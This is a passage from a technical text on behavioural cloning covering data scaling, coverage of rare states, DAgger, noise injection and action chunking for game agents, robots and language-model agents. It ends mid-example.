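### NetHack and the limits of a single demonstrator

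In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured how much a clone gains from more data and computation in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The clones imitated AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules. The researchers extended an existing collection of about 3 billion recorded steps to about 55 billion and trained networks with 200,000 to 200 million parameters, using from 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

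For each compute budget, one network size gave the lowest loss. Networks that were too small could not fit the data, and those that were too large used up the budget before training on enough samples. The best size grew as the budget to the power 0.61 and the number of samples as the budget to the power 0.39, so with ten times the compute, the best network was about four times as large and trained on 2.5 times as many samples.

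The game score also rose smoothly with the budget, but the network with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest score. For 40 billion samples, the fitted curves put the best network size at 138 million parameters for loss and 32 million for score.

The best clone, trained on 55 billion examples, scored 7,784 points with the standard character, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier method that used only recorded data. That was 45% of the 17,274 points that its demonstrator, AutoAscend, averaged in the recordings. AutoAscend was itself weak compared with human players, who average about 127,000. Tuyls and colleagues predicted that the clone's score would level off well below AutoAscend's. One suspected cause is that AutoAscend used information the clone lacked, such as events from thousands of steps earlier.

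Results were very different on eight Atari games, which mostly show everything relevant on the screen. With about a billion samples per game, clones matched the demonstrator in seven of the eight, and their scores then levelled off at the demonstrator's average. A large volume of data can bring a clone up to the level of a single demonstrator, but a consistent demonstrator makes few independent mistakes for averaging to remove.

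### Games scraped from the internet

Pearce and Zhu used one dataset for wide coverage and another for good play. They first recorded 95 hours of Counter-Strike by joining public servers as a spectator, with a script that followed the best current player. The recordings did not include the players' key presses, so they used rules to infer them from changes in variables such as position and ammunition. They trained the network on these data, then on 3.3 hours of clean demonstrations from one player in the top 10%, who used only the controls and information available to the agent. The resulting agent played about as well as the game's built-in opponent at medium difficulty.

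Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, apply the idea to more than 1,000 games. They found 71,000 hours of internet video in which players show their gamepad in a corner of the picture, and trained a network to detect which buttons were pressed. On test recordings, the network was correct in 96% of frames. They hid the gamepad from the policy, which could otherwise have learned to copy the display.

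The policy trained on the full 71,000 hours was inactive too often, so Magne and colleagues kept only segments in which the player pressed something at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours. The filter improves the balance of actions but also removes situations in which a good player waits.

The resulting clone could carry out some tasks in a wide range of games without further training. Magne and colleagues also left one game out of the corpus, then fine-tuned the network on it. With 30 hours of recordings from that game, the fine-tuned network succeeded up to 52% more often, in relative terms, than the same network trained from scratch. When they varied the amount of data, the average gain was about 10%, so the benefit of training on other games first depends heavily on the task.

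*Game-TARS* (2025) uses a different mixture of over 500 billion tokens from game trajectories, computer use and other material. It reports about twice the previous best success rate on open-ended Minecraft tasks.

### Robot corpora

Robotics has no equivalent of the internet's store of text, so companies have been recording large corpora of robot data. *Scalable Behavior Cloning* tests how much pretraining on such a corpus helps when a policy is later trained on a single task. For four tasks that need precise finger control, such as pulling a credit card out of a wallet, it compares policies trained from scratch with policies pretrained on 3,500 or 7,000 hours of varied data. On every task, more pretraining data gave a better final policy.

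*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) measures success on 100 real-robot tasks without any training for those tasks, using scenes, lighting and objects that are not in the training data. Increasing the robot demonstrations from 300 to 30,000 hours raised success on one robot from 17.1% to 44.1%, or about four percentage points for each doubling of the data. If that rate continued, another 27 points would require three million hours of demonstrations, which is more than 340 years of continuous recording.

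Success on a skill correlated strongly (0.80) with the amount of data the corpus held for that skill, so total hours are a poor guide to performance on any particular task. However, coverage carried over between robots. A second robot supplied less than 2% of the data, but its success rate still rose from 13.4% to 31.1%.

Unlike a plain behavioural clone, GE-Act 2.0 first predicts how the scene should look a moment later, then works out which action leads there. The part that works out the action can learn from failed attempts, because a recording of a robot dropping a cup still shows what happens when the gripper opens. Poor demonstrations can therefore widen coverage without teaching the robot to make the same choices.

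Other projects also find that performance improves with more data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), success in unfamiliar conditions rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data between 200 and 3,000 hours. The smaller corpora were subsets of the larger ones, so variety presumably grew with volume, and the trend can't show which mattered. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that prediction error fell steadily as recordings of people's own hands increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and that results on real robots improved correspondingly.

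*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of data from people who carried hand-held grippers through homes, shops and workplaces, with no robot present. In tests with up to 20,000 of those hours and networks of 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, the amount of data affected prediction error more than network size did. Models trained on a quarter of the data or less began to overfit. For now, such robot policies seem to be limited by data rather than by model capacity.

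Even with a large corpus, operators needed to be consistent. The 3,500-hour corpus includes people folding cardboard boxes, yet the policy pretrained on it never folded one successfully. *Scalable Behavior Cloning* attributes this to operators doing the task in different ways, which makes their data hard to fit. Adding ten hours of demonstrations from operators with stricter instructions raised the success rate to 24%.

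### Language-model agents with a stronger model as teacher

Developers of language-model agents often take their demonstrations from a larger model. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a behavioural-cloning baseline made by fine-tuning two smaller models on 200 successful trajectories from Qwen-Plus. The tasks were household chores (ALFWorld) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), both in text-based simulations.

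| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, the demonstrator | 82.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before cloning | 33.5% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after cloning | 66.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before cloning | 75.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after cloning | 86.2% | 48.4% |

Two hundred trajectories would be very few for a network trained from scratch, but these models could already read the descriptions and form sensible commands, so much of the coverage presumably came from pretraining. The larger clone slightly outscored its demonstrator on both sets of tasks. It learned only from the demonstrator's successes, which may have helped. However, the margins are below four points on a few hundred test tasks and could be due to chance.

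Keeping only successful runs also changes which states the data cover. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and the teacher solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. After filtering, nine out of ten demonstrations concern easy problems. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) found this problem in agents that repair software. Adding demonstrations for problems that the teacher would have failed without help raised the share of problems solved by 8.0 percentage points.

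Another difficulty is that an agent's recorded response contains much more than its action. A web agent may write several sentences of reasoning and a revised plan before it clicks a button. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured a small model's loss on a strong teacher's corrections. Most of the loss came from the teacher's wording, and only a few percent came from the tokens of the corrected action. A student can therefore reduce its loss substantially by copying the teacher's style without making better decisions.

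### Coverage inherited from pretraining

If later training or a selection step is going to pick out a model's good answers, these answers need not be the commonest. They only need enough probability to turn up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when next-token training provides this. Their *coverage profile* describes the trained model, whereas the coverage assumption of behavioural cloning describes the data:

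Cov_N = Pr[ π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here π_D is the distribution that produced the corpus, π̂ is the trained model, x is a prompt and y is a complete response drawn from π_D. The profile is the share of the corpus's responses that are at least N times as likely under π_D as under π̂, so lower values are better.

N corresponds to the number of attempts in *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a scoring program keeps the best. A hundred attempts include the right answer 63% of the time if its probability is 1% per attempt, but only 1% of the time if its probability is 0.01%. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N works if the model has a good coverage profile, and only then.

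Best-of-N can succeed where a majority vote fails. If 60% of the sources share a mistake and 40% are right, the most common answer is always wrong, but five random attempts include at least one right answer 92% of the time. Unlike a majority vote, best-of-N needs some way to recognise the right answer.

The average cloning loss is a poor guide to coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile of the model with the lowest log loss need not get worse as responses get longer, provided that the model class contains the corpus distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corpus and the model, taken over whole responses, can still grow in proportion to their length, which would suggest that long responses need exponentially more attempts. In their experiments on a graph problem, the divergence grew with response length while coverage stayed the same. During one training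 run, coverage got worse while the divergence was still improving, so the last checkpoint was not the best starting point for best-of-N.

Coverage here is relative to the corpus. Chen and colleagues assume that the corpus contains good responses to the task with at least some minimum probability, and they think next-token training is unlikely to work otherwise.

One of their examples also shows how a model can lose a rare outcome. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the corpus contains 1,000 independent examples, there is a 37% chance that the event appears in none of them. The best-fitting model then gives the event a probability of zero and will never produce it, however many times it is sampled. This barely changes the coverage profile, which weights the event by its frequency of 0.1%. A model can therefore have good average coverage and still be unable to produce the one response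 a user needs.

### States that stay rare at any scale

Some states are rare because they combine many ordinary features. Each additional yes-or-no feature, such as whether a drawer is open, doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the corpus offsets only one more feature. A clone can handle new combinations only by generalising from their individual features, as the chess models had to do after the opening.

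Others result from rare events. If an event happens once in 10,000 hours on average, a corpus of 3,500 hours has a 70% chance of not containing it. A corpus of 100,000 hours would contain about ten examples, possibly all from different places and with different operator responses.

Coverage also depends on what people choose to record. In the NitroGen corpus, 15 games have more than 1,000 hours each, while over 150 have an hour or less. Adding videos in the same proportions would mostly add footage of the popular games. No corpus, however large, includes websites or products that appeared after it was recorded.

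The states that follow a clone's own mistakes also remain a small share of a larger corpus. Suppose skilled operators get into an awkward grip once in 100,000 episodes and the clone does so once in 100. A corpus a hundred times larger contains a hundred times as many recoveries from that grip, but their share of the training loss is unchanged, and the clone still needs them a thousand times as often as the operators did.

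The same applies when the teacher is a stronger model. Ishmam and Marino note that cloning trains a web agent only on pages that the teacher reached. They had the teacher rewrite the student's failed runs, a method related to DAgger, and gained 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over cloning and other baselines. In box folding, too, the fine-tuned robot generally attempted the right steps but failed to make the small adjustments needed to finish. Its developers had operators take over when the robot got stuck, rather than recording many more complete folds.

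## Measuring coverage and widening it

When a cloned policy fails, an engineer needs to check whether the training data include the states it reached. If those states are missing, recording more of the same kind of demonstrations may add none of them.

### Why held-out loss says little

The loss on held-out demonstrations is an average over only the states that the demonstrator reached. On the grid, a clone can have a perfect loss even if it would drive into the wall from every cell off the operator's usual route.

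Park and Levine trained clones in OCBench, their benchmark with human-like scripted demonstrators. The clones learned from an endless stream of new demonstrations of a two-block task and a Tower of Hanoi task, and only the scale of the inputs varied. One version used hand-picked scales for the numbers that describe the state, another standardised them all to the same range, and two more standardised them and then multiplied the x, y and z coordinates by 0.1 or by 10. All four versions contained the same information. The clones' losses on training and held-out data were almost indistinguishable, but their success rates differed substantially.

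Park and Levine are fairly confident that the clones generalise differently to states outside the data. A network tends to respond more strongly to inputs with a larger scale. Where recordings are dense, the data make all four clones act alike, but elsewhere each extrapolates differently. For instance, a policy that responds mainly to the block's position may cope better with a new situation than one that responds mainly to the robot's joint angles.

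To check this, they measured the clones' error in the states that the clones reached. In each such state of the Hanoi task, the scripted demonstrator made a fresh plan, and they compared its action with the clone's. This test-time error differed between the four versions and tracked success better than the held-out error did. In another comparison, between clones that received camera images and clones that received the state as numbers, the two kinds of error showed opposite trends. However, test-time error can be large even when the clone's action is good, for example if the fresh plan passes an obstacle on the left and the clone passes it on the right.

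Held-out loss can even improve while the clone gets worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) trained a clone on a simulated system they had designed to be hard to imitate. The clone's held-out loss fell throughout training, but it performed worse and worse when it ran by itself. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) reports a similar problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a big obstacle was often poor generalisation to states outside the data rather than poor learning on states inside it.

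### Tests that run the clone

In a *full rollout*, the clone carries out the whole task from an ordinary starting state. Rollouts measure what the user cares about, but they need many repetitions. Fifteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 51% and 91%, and 100 trials without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of 3%. Repetition is easy in simulation. Park and Levine ran 500 rollouts per checkpoint for their benchmark results and averaged the last five checkpoints, which guards against picking a lucky one. But *Physical AI* points out that every attempt on a real robot takes time, equipment and often a person to supervise or reset the scene, and a failure may break something.

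Rollouts miss situations that the chosen starting states rarely lead to. They also don't show why the clone failed. An engineer can learn more by saving the states from each failed rollout and asking the demonstrator what it would have done in them. The clone's first action that differs seriously from the demonstrator's usually comes well before the visible failure.

A *perturbed start* places the clone off the usual path at the beginning of an episode. On the grid, an engineer would start it once in each of the sixteen cells that the operator never entered. This test can show that the clone hasn't learned to recover, even if ordinary rollouts seldom go wrong. Some states are impossible for anyone to recover from, so the demonstrator should attempt the same starts for comparison.

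Perturbed starts can be unrealistic because the engineer picks the perturbations. An arm that starts five centimetres too far left and at rest is in a different state from an arm that drifted there and is still moving. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, note that a clone's errors enter the state only through its actions. A more realistic test is therefore to replace a few of the clone's commands mid-rollout with slightly wrong ones, then let it continue.

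A third measure is the *distance to the nearest recorded state*. For every state in a rollout, a program finds the most similar state in the training data and measures the distance between them. The same calculation on held-out demonstrations provides a baseline. If 95% of the held-out states lie within two centimetres of a recorded state, but a third of the clone's states lie further away than that, the clone is leaving the covered region. This test needs no demonstrator and can also run as an alarm during normal use.

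The result depends on how the program measures distance. If a state records the gripper's height in metres and its rotation in degrees, an error of ten centimetres in height adds only 0.1 to the distance, but an error of one degree in rotation adds 1. With camera images, a cloud passing the window may change every pixel, while a missing screw changes only a few. Distance also doesn't measure the quality of the recorded actions. If a clone fails in states very close to recorded ones, the cause is more likely to be contradictory demonstrations, missing inputs or too small a network, and wider coverage probably won't help.

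### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects labels in the states that the clone reaches. Ross and colleagues define it as follows:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the current policy act, and save the states it reaches. Optionally, let the demonstrator choose each action with probability β, and lower β from round to round.
3. Ask the demonstrator for its action in every saved state.
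4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 3 the demonstrator only labels the states, and its labels do not affect which states the episode visits. Santana describes the job as deciding whether to agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

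The guarantee for DAgger comes from the theory of *no-regret* learning. In each round, the learner commits to a policy before anyone knows which states that policy will reach, and its loss for the round is its error in those states. A learner has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means it is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. After enough rounds, the average loss of the N trained policies is close to ε_N, the average loss of the best single policy on all the collected states. At least one of the trained policies must be as good as their average, so its error rate is near ε_N in the states that it reaches itself, where cloning alone does not control the error.

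For recoverable tasks, where one wrong action reduces the return by at most u, the lost return is at most uHε_N plus a constant. The proof requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uH. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the theorem does not strictly apply to most current clones. The guarantee is also weak if no single policy in the class can fit the demonstrator's answers in all the collected states.

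Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game in which a plain clone kept falling off the track, however much data it was trained on. In each round, a person labelled about 1,000 images, or one lap. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. At five labels per second, labelling fifteen laps takes about 50 minutes.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain clone had no data on standing right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger's clones reached that position during training, received labels for it and eventually learned to get out. The best version of DAgger covered an average distance of 3,030 in stages about 4,250 long. It let the planner choose half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on. Without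 this help, the average was 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that the unaided early clones filled the dataset with near-identical scenes of Mario stuck in one place.

DAgger helps less when mistakes hardly change the next input. In a handwriting test, a program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as one of its inputs. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%.

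The method's main drawbacks are that labelling is tedious for people, unfinished policies can take a robot into dangerous states, and repeated retraining uses a lot of computation (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017, *DART*). A person who labels a drive in real time has to turn a steering wheel that doesn't control the car. In the *DART* simulation of a walking humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran while collecting data earned over 80% less reward than the demonstrator. A real robot running such a policy would probably fall often during training.

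### DAgger for language-model agents

DAgger is attractive for training smaller language models because a larger one can do the labelling without fatigue. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied it to agents that repair software faults. An action here is one turn, which may contain reasoning and a command. The teacher was a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion.

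At each turn, the teacher's action is carried out with probability β, and the student's otherwise. The teacher writes an action in either case, and the student trains on it with the ordinary cloning loss. β falls towards zero over the rounds. Without the teacher's turns early on, a weak student would soon spoil most attempts, and the teacher would mostly be labelling situations where success was no longer possible. In another version, the student works alone for the first part of an attempt and the teacher finishes it, with the student's part growing as training proceeds.

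Li and colleagues trained on 2,338 repair tasks from SWE-Gym. They compared DAgger with three alternatives, which were fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs (cloning with a filter), reinforcement learning and *on-policy distillation*. In distillation, the strongest of the three, the student acts alone and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to the student's words. The table shows the share of tasks the agents solved.

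| Student | Test set | On-policy distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks | 16.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | 26.2% | 29.8% |

On the held-out tasks, one percentage point is a single task, so those differences could easily be chance. The differences on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, are more convincing because they are similar for both students. Distillation also trains on states that the student reaches, so DAgger's lead over it must have another cause, perhaps the teacher's help in early attempts. DAgger's lead over plain cloning is at least as large and is better evidence that wider coverage helps. The alternative version, in which the teacher finishes each attempt,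 also beat plain cloning and was roughly level with distillation.

DAgger needs only the teacher's text, whereas distillation needs its word probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. However, DAgger requires a teacher answer for every turn in every round, including the turns that the student carries out. Ishmam and Marino reduced the number of answers needed by having the teacher rewrite only their web agents' failed runs.

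### Disturbing the demonstrator

*Noise injection* produces examples of recovery without running a partly trained clone. While a person operates the robot, the software adds small random disturbances to the commands. The arm drifts off course, the operator steers it back, and the recording pairs each off-course state with the command the operator intended. If the operator commands a movement of 2 millimetres to the left and the software changes it to 5 millimetres, the recorded label is still 2 millimetres.

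The disturbances should resemble the mistakes the clone will make. DART, an algorithm by Laskey and colleagues, estimates those mistakes repeatedly. It trains a clone on some initial demonstrations, then measures how the clone's commands differ from the operator's. If the clone often errs sideways but rarely vertically, the next disturbances are mostly sideways. DART then scales the disturbances to the total error expected of the finished clone, collects more demonstrations and retrains the clone on all the demonstrations collected so far.

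Laskey and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding the noise. An undisturbed, deterministic demonstrator never produces a trajectory that contains one of the clone's mistakes, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clone's trajectories to the demonstrator's is infinite, and a bound based on it is useless. Gaussian noise gives every command some probability, which makes the divergence finite. Laskey and colleagues assume that the disturbances do not change how the operator acts, but acknowledge that this may not hold for people.

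In one test of DART, a robot had to push groceries aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each gave ten undisturbed demonstrations, followed by 30 more for each method. Plain cloning succeeded in 49% of tests. DART succeeded in 79% when the injected noise had three times the estimated variance, and in 72% when it had six times. The rate may have dropped because the stronger disturbances were too much for the operators to handle. In the humanoid simulation, DART matched DAgger's final performance with a third of the computing time, and the disturbances lowered the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during collection.

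### When small errors grow exponentially

Under the bounds discussed so far, a clone's losses grow at most with the square of the horizon. The bounds depend on how often the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's. That measure makes sense for chess moves or words, but not for steering angles, which a clone never matches exactly.

The outcome then depends on whether small deviations grow or shrink. Suppose a clone makes an initial error of 0.01, nothing corrects it, and it grows by 20% per step. After 50 steps the error is 0.01 × 1.2⁵⁰, or about 91. Better training helps little, since halving the initial error delays the same outcome by less than four steps. If deviations instead shrink by 20% per step, the clone can make a new error of 0.01 at every step and the total never exceeds 0.05.

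One might expect trouble only with robots that are unstable by nature, such as one balancing on two legs. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can also occur in systems that are *stable* in a strong sense. Let x and x′ be the states of two copies of the system that start in different places and receive commands u and u′. The system is stable if, for some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1,

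‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ Cρᵗ⁻¹‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖,

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. Under identical commands the copies draw together exponentially fast, and the effect of any single wrong command fades.

In one constructed family of tasks, the system is stable both by itself and under the demonstrator's control. The demonstrator is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state. A learner can get a small error, εₙ, on the demonstrator's states from n demonstrations. But for any method that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, some task in the family gives a loss of at least order 1.05ᴴ · εₙ when the policy runs for H steps, up to a cap that depends on how sharply the policy may react. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Adding the same random noise to the clone's actions in every state doesn't help. Offline reinforcement learning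 doesn't help either, because the result covers every method that learns only from the recordings.

The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In a simplified version, the clone's deviation x becomes either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u at the next step, where u is its correction. The demonstrator never deviates, so the clone cannot learn the sign from the data. The correction u = −1.2x removes the deviation in one step if the sign is plus but multiplies it by −2.4 if the sign is minus. Among rules that make u a fixed multiple of x, the safest is u = 0, and the deviation still grows by 20% per step.

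This simplified system is unstable when left alone. In the stable construction, a policy that did nothing would be safe but would fail to imitate the demonstrator. Copying the demonstrator's reactions along the recorded directions cancels the forces that kept the system stable. In the simulations, random commands caused larger errors than the clones did at first, but those errors didn't build up, and over longer runs random commands beat every learned policy.

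Policies outside the smooth, deterministic class can do better. In the simplified example, a clone with memory could try one correction and switch its sign if the deviation didn't shrink. In the simulations, diffusion policies, which sample their actions, had smaller errors than plain clones, and executing actions in chunks reduced the errors further. But if the system may be unstable on its own and has enough dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 2ᴴ · εₙ, up to a constant cap, for every policy, including those with memory. Over 20 steps, the factor 2ᴴ is about a million.

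These are worst cases that depend on the learner not knowing how the system responds to commands and on the data being narrow. In the same paper, Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough in all directions and the demonstrator steers back after disturbances.

### Two ways to prevent the growth

Zhang and colleagues, including Simchowitz and Pfrommer, respond to these results with guarantees for action chunking and noise injection. Chunking works if the robot is stable by itself. Suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step when the clone doesn't react, but each time it reads its sensors, it reacts wrongly and doubles the deviation. A clone that reads its sensors at every step multiplies the deviation by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per step. If it reads them only every eight steps, the factor is 2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.86 per chunk,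 and the deviation dies out. The minimum chunk length is seven steps in this example, and it would be fourteen if each reaction quadrupled the deviation. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a reaction multiplies the deviation.

With long enough chunks, the theorem limits the total squared deviation from the demonstrator to a constant times the clone's error on the demonstrator's data, however long the episode is. The clone must execute the whole chunk; the guarantee does not apply if it predicts many actions but executes only the first. The proof also assumes that every chunk would keep some model of the robot stable, though that model may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues do not enforce this condition in training and name it as a limitation.

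Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy only sets a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and holds it. On robomimic's Tool Hang task, slightly longer action chunks sharply raised the success rate, even though the demonstrator was a deterministic policy without pauses or hidden plans. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

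For robots that are unstable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues add noise during the demonstrations. Their result requires that the demonstrator steers back after disturbances, that its policy and the robot's dynamics are smooth, and that the noise is small enough for the degree of smoothness. The bound on the total squared deviation is then proportional to H/σ² times the clone's error on the data, where σ is the size of the noise. It grows linearly with the horizon H instead of exponentially. This doesn't contradict the 2ᴴ bound, which applies to recordings of an undisturbed demonstrator.

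The noise added to the robot's commands is equally strong in all directions and doesn't need to be tuned to the clone's errors. Those errors also enter through the commands, so the robot amplifies them in the same directions as the noise. Random noise therefore produces the most varied data in the directions where the clone's errors would grow fastest. Directions that the commands hardly affect need little coverage, so the clone needs much less than full coverage of states.

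When noise is added during recording, the labels must be the demonstrator's intended actions, as in DART. In HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic at a noise level that improved the clone when the labels were the intended actions. Some runs should be free of noise, because random pushes to either side do not cancel exactly on a curved path, and a clone trained only on disturbed runs learns a slightly shifted route. The theorem uses half of each kind, but in practice the proportion hardly mattered once there were enough disturbed runs.

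A single round of data collection with this simple noise performed as well as DAgger and DART in HalfCheetah. It was more reliable than either in a humanoid simulation, because DAgger suffered from poor early policies and DART sometimes shaped its noise too aggressively. In simulations by Laskey and colleagues, however, equal noise in all directions performed badly. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Their untuned noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every control, while Zhang and colleagues describe even disturbances of about 0.4 as sizable for controls that range from −1 to 1.

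### Which remedy a project can use

The choice between DAgger and noise injection depends largely on the demonstrator. A solver or a larger language model can label any state with some extra computing time, so DAgger suits it well, as long as the unfinished clone runs in a simulator or on an isolated computer. Human operators are better at correcting a disturbance they can feel than at labelling someone else's drive, so noise injection is usually more practical for them, as long as a sudden jolt can't hurt anybody or break anything.

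Action chunking needs neither new data nor an available demonstrator, so it is the easiest remedy to try on an arm with position control. It is unsuitable for a robot that must react constantly to stay upright. Near a ditch, adding disturbances or letting a partly trained clone drive is dangerous, so the engineer has to use simulation or altered recordings, such as ALVINN's shifted images.

Some remedies also work together. Zhang and colleagues found that noise injection can further improve chunked policies on Tool Hang with 50 demonstrations, even though the arm is stable and chunking alone already satisfies the theorem.

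## Random events that lead outside the demonstrated states

Behavioural cloning can work in a random environment. If an operator records demonstrations on a wet floor, the robot slides during the recordings, so the data include the operator's response to each slide. Most of the guarantees for cloning hold in both random and deterministic environments.

Random events cause failures in four situations. The dataset may be too small to include the less common outcomes. Conditions may have been calmer when the demonstrations were recorded than when the clone is used. Somebody may have selected the demonstrations by outcome, which keeps lucky decisions along with good ones. Finally, the demonstrator may have known something that the clone can't observe, such as the outcome itself. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) proves that in random environments even a long memory may not make up for the missing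 information.

Scarce data and calm recordings can both leave the clone without an example for a state that a random event takes it to, but they need different remedies. Suppose that each of the eight moves on the usual route across the grid has a 5% chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell. The probability that twenty demonstrations include no slip at a particular move is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the clone will lack examples for about three of the eight slips. With a hundred demonstrations, the probability falls to 0.6%. But if the operator recorded on a dry floor, where no slips occur, more recordings under the same conditions would not add any.

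An engineer can distinguish the two cases by counting events that the robot doesn't cause. If a conveyor belt jams once in 50 attempts during use but never jammed in 1,000 recordings, the recordings were made under conditions where jams were less likely.

### Replaying recorded actions

On the dry grid, a robot without sensors can reach the charger by repeating eight recorded moves. Every move has the same result as it did in the recording, so each recorded action is right for the cell the robot is in. If each move has a 5% chance of a slip, the robot completes all eight without slipping only 66% of the time, and a route of 100 moves only 0.6% of the time. After a slip, the robot carries out moves that the operator chose for other cells.

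*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrated this on Atari games, nearly all of which run identically whenever the player makes the same moves. A program called the Brute searched for good sequences of actions and repeated the best one it had found. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a reinforcement-learning system that chooses its actions from the screen image, averaged 3,501. The researchers then introduced *sticky actions*, which gave the game a 25% chance at every step of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. When both programs learned the game from scratch under this rule, the Brute averaged 308 points and DQN averaged 3,123.

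The Brute treats every history of actions and images as a separate state, and random action repeats make a long history very unlikely to occur twice. DQN, by contrast, could apply what it had learned whenever a similar screen appeared.

Replays can fail even if nobody adds noise. In *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026), operators controlled simulated robot hands and recorded 4,112 successful demonstrations. When the researchers restored each starting state in the same simulator and replayed the recorded actions, 78% of the replays succeeded. The success rate was 98% for opening and closing things but 65% for insertion, where tiny differences in the simulator's contact calculations can add up until a part misses its hole. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replays real robots' actions in simulation, where slight errors in an object's position can also make a replay fail. Its software therefore makes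 up to eight attempts, moving the object by up to a centimetre along each axis, and stops when one succeeds.

A cloned policy chooses each action from the current state, so it need not fail after a random event as a replay of recorded actions does. In a deterministic task, though, it can succeed only because each action takes it to the next recorded state. Its success rate is then no evidence that it could cope with other states.

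Varying the starting state is only a partial test. "Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" notes that programs like the Brute still perform well from random starts, because the rest of the game remains deterministic. Random events during the episode are a better test, but they can also make the task harder for every player. In Q\*bert, a player loses a life after a single wrong jump off the pyramid, so replacing actions with random ones lowers even a perfect player's score. Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action, are milder because the player can send a neutral action before reaching the edge. As with perturbed starts, the demonstrator should therefore be tested with the same noise for comparison.

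### Steady demonstrations, shaky hands

Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, constructed a small task in which the demonstrations contain less randomness than the learner faces. The learner descends a tree with seven levels and earns rewards only on the leftmost path. In every state, one action leads back up to the previous branching point. The demonstrator always follows the leftmost path, but the learner has "shaky hands", meaning that a random action replaces the one it chose with a probability of 20%.

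The chance that a descent of six moves includes no random action is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Some random actions happen to be correct, but the others take the clone to a branch that the demonstrator never visited. The correct action there is to go back up, which the demonstrator never needed to do, so the data lack both the state and the action. Wu and Choudhury found that the clone could not recover, whereas methods that also practised in the shaky tree learned to return to the left-hand path and earned more reward.

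The demonstrations were optimal for steady hands, and the clone could copy them perfectly on the leftmost path. If the demonstrator's hands had been equally shaky, the recordings would have included wrong turns followed by the upward move, which are the examples cloning needed.

### The chance that the next state is covered

When recording conditions do match, the remaining concern is the amount of data. Belkhale and colleagues derive a formula for it. Suppose that the clone acts exactly like the demonstrator in some state, and that the next state varies at random around a fixed point. The variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each of the state's d dimensions. The data contain N recorded next states that followed the same starting state. The probability that the clone's next state lies within a tolerance ε of at least one of them, in every dimension, is

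P = 1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)ᵈ)ᴺ.

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. The term erf(ε/2σ) is the probability that two independent outcomes differ by at most ε in one dimension. The tolerance ε is a crude proxy for how far the clone can generalise from a recorded state.

Take an arm with seven joints, so that d = 7, and let ε and σ both be 0.1.

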